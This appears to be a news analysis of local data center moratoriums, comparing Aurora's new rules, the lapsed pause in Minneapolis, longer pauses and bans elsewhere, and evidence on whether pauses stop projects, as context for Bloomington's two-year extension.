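| Aurora, Illinois | 180 days | None reported | Applications already filed, remodels | New rules in March 2026 |
| Minneapolis | 6 months | None outside downtown | Downtown centers under 350,000 square feet | Lapsed after the mayor vetoed new rules |
| Oklahoma City | Extended through 2027 | Above 75 megawatts | Two named projects | Another pause |
| Georgetown, Kentucky | Extended through June 2027 | None reported | None reported | Another pause, with a hyperscale ban in drafting |
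| Prince George's County, Maryland | 2-year extension | Hyperscale only | None reported | Another pause, which ends early if the county passes a law |
| Marshall County, Indiana | 2 years | None reported | None reported | Permanent ban |

### How Aurora wrote its rules

When Bloomington adopted its first pause, council member Abby Scott named Aurora, a city of about 180,000 people west of Chicago, as the model. Aurora used to treat data centers as warehouses, so a developer could build one without a public hearing or a council vote. Planning director Tracey Vacek said the first center drew hardly any complaints, but noise complaints grew as bigger ones arrived and expanded, according to Illinois Public Media's *In data center hubs Aurora and DeKalb, two different approaches*.

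On September 25, 2025, the Aurora City Council stopped new applications for data centers and warehouses for 180 days. The pause also covered expansions of existing centers, according to The Voice's *Aurora City Council approves six-month data center moratorium*. Developers who had already filed complete applications could proceed, and others could ask for a hardship exception.

Four senior officials, responsible for development, planning, sustainability and legal affairs, led the work. They had three months to report their findings, according to the City of Aurora's *New Data Center and Warehouse Regulations* (2026). They held public meetings, surveyed residents and borrowed ideas from other cities.

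Aurora's council approved the new rules on March 24, 2026, almost exactly when the pause ran out. Staff had already invoked a one-time 30-day extension in case members needed longer, according to the City of Aurora's *City Council Approves Regulations on Data Centers* (2026). Members also had a strong reason to finish, because staff warned in a presentation (City of Aurora, 2026) that without the package, new data centers would go back to having "no requirements, no public input." Bloomington's council faces less pressure because its 2025 standards would still apply if its pause ended without new rules.

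### What Aurora now requires

Every new data center in Aurora needs a public hearing and council approval. The developer must submit studies of noise, water and energy, and sign a development agreement. Data centers can go only in manufacturing districts or in areas for offices, research and light industry.

Chillers, the machines that cool the building, must be at least 1,500 feet from homes, schools and hospitals if on the roof, or 1,000 feet if on the ground. Generators must also be 1,000 feet away and can't go on the roof. One alderman tried and failed to raise the distance to half a mile, according to the Daily Herald's *Aurora restricts where new data centers can be built*. Zoning administrator John Curley said that even without that change, few places in Aurora would qualify unless a developer tore down existing buildings.

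A draft of the zoning text that the City of Aurora (2026) revised in mid-March lets a data center keep its approval if someone later builds a house inside the required distance.

The draft limits a center's total electricity use to 1.2 times what its computing equipment uses, so a center with 50 megawatts of servers could draw up to 60 megawatts in all. This limits waste, although the city describes it as a limit on energy consumption. A center ten times as large could meet the same limit.

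**Renewables and storage.** A new or expanded center must have either on-site renewable generation equal to 25% of its peak demand or storage that can supply half of peak demand for 15 minutes. For the 60-megawatt center, that means 15 megawatts of generation or 7.5 megawatt-hours of storage. That much solar would cover roughly 75 to 150 acres, while the batteries would probably fit on less than one. Most developers would presumably choose the batteries, which add no clean energy. Fifteen minutes of storage can help the grid through a brief disturbance, but it does little to meet demand over a whole summer afternoon. If neither option is feasible on the site, the developer can pay for renewables or storage elsewhere.

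The draft allows 0.2 liters of drinking water per kilowatt-hour of computing. A data center with 50 megawatts of servers could use about 63,000 gallons a day, roughly an eighth of what a fully evaporative system would use. According to the city's summary, the final rules prohibit evaporative cooling, but the draft prohibits it only with drinking water. The difference would matter in Bloomington, where a developer might be able to buy treated wastewater for cooling.

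Aurora's draft limited noise at the property line to 59 decibels by day and 49 at night. The final limits may be stricter, since NPR Illinois' *Aurora passes some of the strongest data center regulations in Illinois* (2026) reports that the council voted to lower maximum sound levels. A developer must verify the sound study after construction to get a final occupancy permit. But the draft uses a decibel scale that gives little weight to low-pitched sound, and neighbors of Aurora's CyrusOne data center complain about a constant low-frequency hum. Bloomington's 2025 standards already limit that kind of noise.

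Operators of both existing and new data centers must report their energy and water use and test their noise every year, and must monitor vibration continuously. They may test no more than two backup generators at a time.

Most of the other rules cover only new centers, which disappointed people who live near CyrusOne, according to CBS News' *Aurora City Council approves proposed restrictions for new data centers*. Under the draft, an older center could keep operating as a warehouse until its owner demolished and rebuilt at least half of a building's footprint. Bloomington has the advantage of writing its rules before any large center arrives.

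Aurora's pause produced rules in a quarter of the time that Bloomington has just added to its own. It is harder to tell whether those rules work. Vacek said the rules had not kept new data centers away, but Aurora already had five in development when the council voted, so new construction isn't good evidence that developers accept the terms. Mayor John Laesch called the rules a "reasonable start."

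He has since advised West Chicago, which adopted its own pause in July after an "explosion" of inquiries. He told officials there that Aurora's existing data centers paid more than $1.9 million in property taxes in 2024, according to the Daily Herald's *Aurora, West Chicago compare notes on success of data center moratoriums* (2026).

### A veto and a lapse in Minneapolis

Minneapolis also set a six-month pause, but it ended with no new rules in place. Much of the likely development was exempt because the pause didn't apply to downtown centers under 350,000 square feet. The city has eight data centers serving tech companies downtown, and council members had heard of interest in up to eight more, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis City Council approves data center ordinance*.

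On November 12, a proposal for a full ban failed and the council passed a compromise, 7 to 6. Data centers could go only in existing buildings, couldn't be a building's main use and couldn't occupy the first or second floor. Each would need the council's approval.

Adam Duininck, who leads the Minneapolis Downtown Council, a business group, objected most to the extra council vote. He had spent months promoting data centers as a use for some of downtown's 9 million square feet of vacant space. His main example was the Sleep Number building, which sold for $235 million, about eight times its previous assessed value. He said two or three projects already in talks could be at risk, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis Downtown Council CEO calls for veto of data center ordinance*.

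Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the city's data center ordinance on November 19, calling it "a de facto ban," according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis data center ordinance vetoed by mayor*. He also thought deciding site by site would lead to arbitrary rules, CBS News' *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes City Council's police chief rejection* reported.

The council failed to override Mayor Frey's veto the next day, and the pause expired on November 21. "Right now as we stand, there is no regulation on data centers," council vice president Jamal Osman said in CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override Mayor Frey's vetoes* (2026). Osman presumably meant rules written for data centers, since the city's general zoning still applies. A replacement ordinance goes to a public hearing on December 14 and probably to the council on December 17, according to the City of Minneapolis' *Data centers*.

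A longer pause would have kept applications out during this dispute but might not have settled it. The council had finished writing its ordinance, and the disagreement was over how strict the ordinance should be. Bloomington could run into the same problem.

### Longer pauses and bans

Oklahoma City's council voted in mid-November to extend its pause through the end of 2027. The pause covers only facilities that could use more than 75 megawatts, 15 times Bloomington's threshold. The city had also exempted the Expand Energy Campus and a facility near an outlet mall. Staff are working with a consultant on zoning rules, and the council can lift the pause early, according to KGOU's *Central Oklahoma cities extend pause on data center development* (2026).

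The neighboring city of Edmond extended its pause, which covers data centers of any size, to the end of June 2027. No developer had approached the city, but council member Barry Moore wanted rules ready in case one did.

Georgetown, Kentucky, has no applications either. Its pause was due to end in September 2026, but the council extended it to December and then to June 30, 2027. The city is now drafting a citywide ban on hyperscale centers, LEX 18 reported. Council member Karen Tingle Sames has been saying for some time that Georgetown doesn't have the resources for a data center, so more study may not have been the main purpose of the latest extension.

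Prince George's County, outside Washington, D.C., is the closest match to Bloomington. Its council also extended earlier pauses by two years, but only for hyperscale projects. According to WTOP, members discussed a shorter period, three abstained, and Tim Adams voted no mainly because of the length. Council chair Krystal Oriadha, who opposes data centers, answered that passing comprehensive legislation would lift the pause. That makes two years a maximum, but it also gives members who like the pause a reason not to finish the legislation.

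Marshall County, Indiana, adopted a two-year pause in February 2025 that later became a permanent ban. The pause was the state's first data center moratorium, and it also covered large solar farms, battery storage and carbon capture. By October 2026, at least 50 of Indiana's 92 counties restricted data centers in some way. Of those, 32 had moratoriums, 14 had regulations and four didn't permit data centers, according to Indiana Public Media's *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers* (2026). DeKalb County's six-month pause had expired earlier in October.

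Therese Dorau, who works on climate policy at the Indiana University institute that keeps the count, said a responsible moratorium gives a government time for research and is not "a permanent decision." Marshall County's pause, however, ended in a permanent decision.

### How unusual two years is

*Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) lists 222 local and state moratoriums as of April 2026, nearly all of them covering data centers. Among the 154 with a stated length, the median was 365 days and the middle half ran from 182 to 365 days, so at least three-quarters were set for a year or less. Only a few were set for 24 months.

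The dataset is useful, but it includes some proposals that never passed, and the number of pauses has grown quickly since April. KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) counted almost 500 communities with a pause or a ban by early October. Counts also depend heavily on method. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, found only 54 local moratoriums in a report released in late July, according to S&P Global. Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how many two-year pauses exist today.

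Bloomington's two-year extension is unusually long for Illinois. In April, the companion list *Illinois Moratoria* (2026) included five moratoria, one of them only proposed, and none longer than 12 months. In Morgan County, west of Springfield, the state's attorney recommended cutting a proposed pause from 12 months to six because the shorter one would be easier to defend in court.

Longer pauses have become more common elsewhere, though they remain contentious. Montgomery County, Maryland, adopted an 18-month pause for data centers of 25 megawatts or more. In Memphis, a proposed 18-month pause failed on a 6–6 tie in October, and the council then passed a 135-day pause by 7 to 5.

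### The November 2026 votes

Voters have favored stricter limits on data centers than many of their councils have. In 2026, at least 50 local ballot measures in 13 states concerned data centers, 41 of them scheduled for November 3. By November 4, voters had decided 47, and 46 of the results favored tighter controls, according to Ballotpedia figures in Newsweek's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026). Some of those 46 results imposed restrictions, and others rejected proposals that would have encouraged development.

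The communities behind the 46 to 1 record weren't typical, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where a project or an organized campaign has already gotten people's attention.

The exit poll is better evidence of wider opinion because it didn't depend on where the measures were on the ballot. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that big majorities of voters opposed building a data center in their community. Most opponents voted for Democrats, but most Republicans didn't want one nearby either, according to CBS News. Voters who expected AI to do more harm than good were more likely to object, so better rules on water and noise may not win all of them over.

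### Whether pauses stop projects or move them

Pauses seem to have done little so far to slow construction nationally. SemiAnalysis, a chip and data center research firm, compared the restrictions in force with records of thousands of projects. About 21,000 megawatts of planned capacity lay in areas with a moratorium, but the firm expected delays to only three projects, totaling about 2,300 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). That is equal to about 6% of the capacity that the firm expected would open in 2027.

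Most projects avoided the pauses because they already had their permits or had started construction. Others were outside the area covered, such as SpaceX's planned center, which is on land that Brownsville, Texas, removed from its city limits. A Pennsylvania township's pause did apply to a project by the developer NorthPoint, because the township adopted it before the company filed for approval. NorthPoint is still pursuing the project.

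SemiAnalysis measured delays to known projects, which is a poor test of a pause like Bloomington's. If the moratorium kept a company from applying to the city, its project wouldn't count as delayed. Archie Hall of *The Economist* also thinks pauses have been "much more bark than bite," but sees a bigger risk that they will deter newer projects. He guesses they will affect where companies build more than whether they build.

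Bommarito describes how pauses could spread when one community closes to data centers and developers look at its neighbors, which then adopt pauses of their own. In Georgia and Michigan, dozens of pauses followed one another within months, which fits that explanation, but imitation would produce the same pattern. An official in Northville, Michigan, said the city had seen what was happening around it and wanted to "be proactive." SemiAnalysis found almost no planned capacity at risk from Michigan's 45 moratoriums, which also suggests that many were precautions. But Bommarito reports at least 16 potential sites there, some of which may have been too early in planning for SemiAnalysis to count.

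Some projects collapse without a pause, so local opposition may cause much of the effect that people credit to moratoriums. Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the AI company Deep Green withdrew its proposal for downtown Lansing, Michigan, in April, three months before the council adopted a 182-day moratorium. In Prosper, Texas, a developer withdrew a $580 million project after a town commission voted 7 to 0 to recommend denial.

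When Hill County became the first Texas county to adopt a moratorium, a developer sued it for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally lack zoning power. The commissioners rescinded the moratorium after two weeks, and the developer dropped the suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees. Bloomington has the zoning power that Hill County lacked, so the case is more relevant to counties than to Illinois cities.

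Industry supporters see pauses as a threat to essential infrastructure. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, an advocacy coalition, compares data centers with railroads and highways, according to La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers*. SemiAnalysis's figures suggest the national danger is small for now, but a city can still lose a project to another part of the country. Minneapolis council member Linea Palmisano said companies would take their business elsewhere.

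Nicole Ghio of Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that campaigns for moratoriums, describes a pause as a chance to "figure out what we're doing before we commit to this huge change." On that view, a pause can succeed without stopping any project if the community uses it to reach a decision. Aurora and Marshall County both used their pauses this way, with opposite results.

DeKalb, Illinois, took neither route and requires little of Meta's data center beyond reading its water meters and applying ordinary rules on height and landscaping. City Manager Bill Nicklas argues against moratoriums and thinks cities should have "some level of trust" in developers. DeKalb has had an easier job than Bloomington might, because the land was always meant for industry and the nearest homes are half a mile to a mile away.
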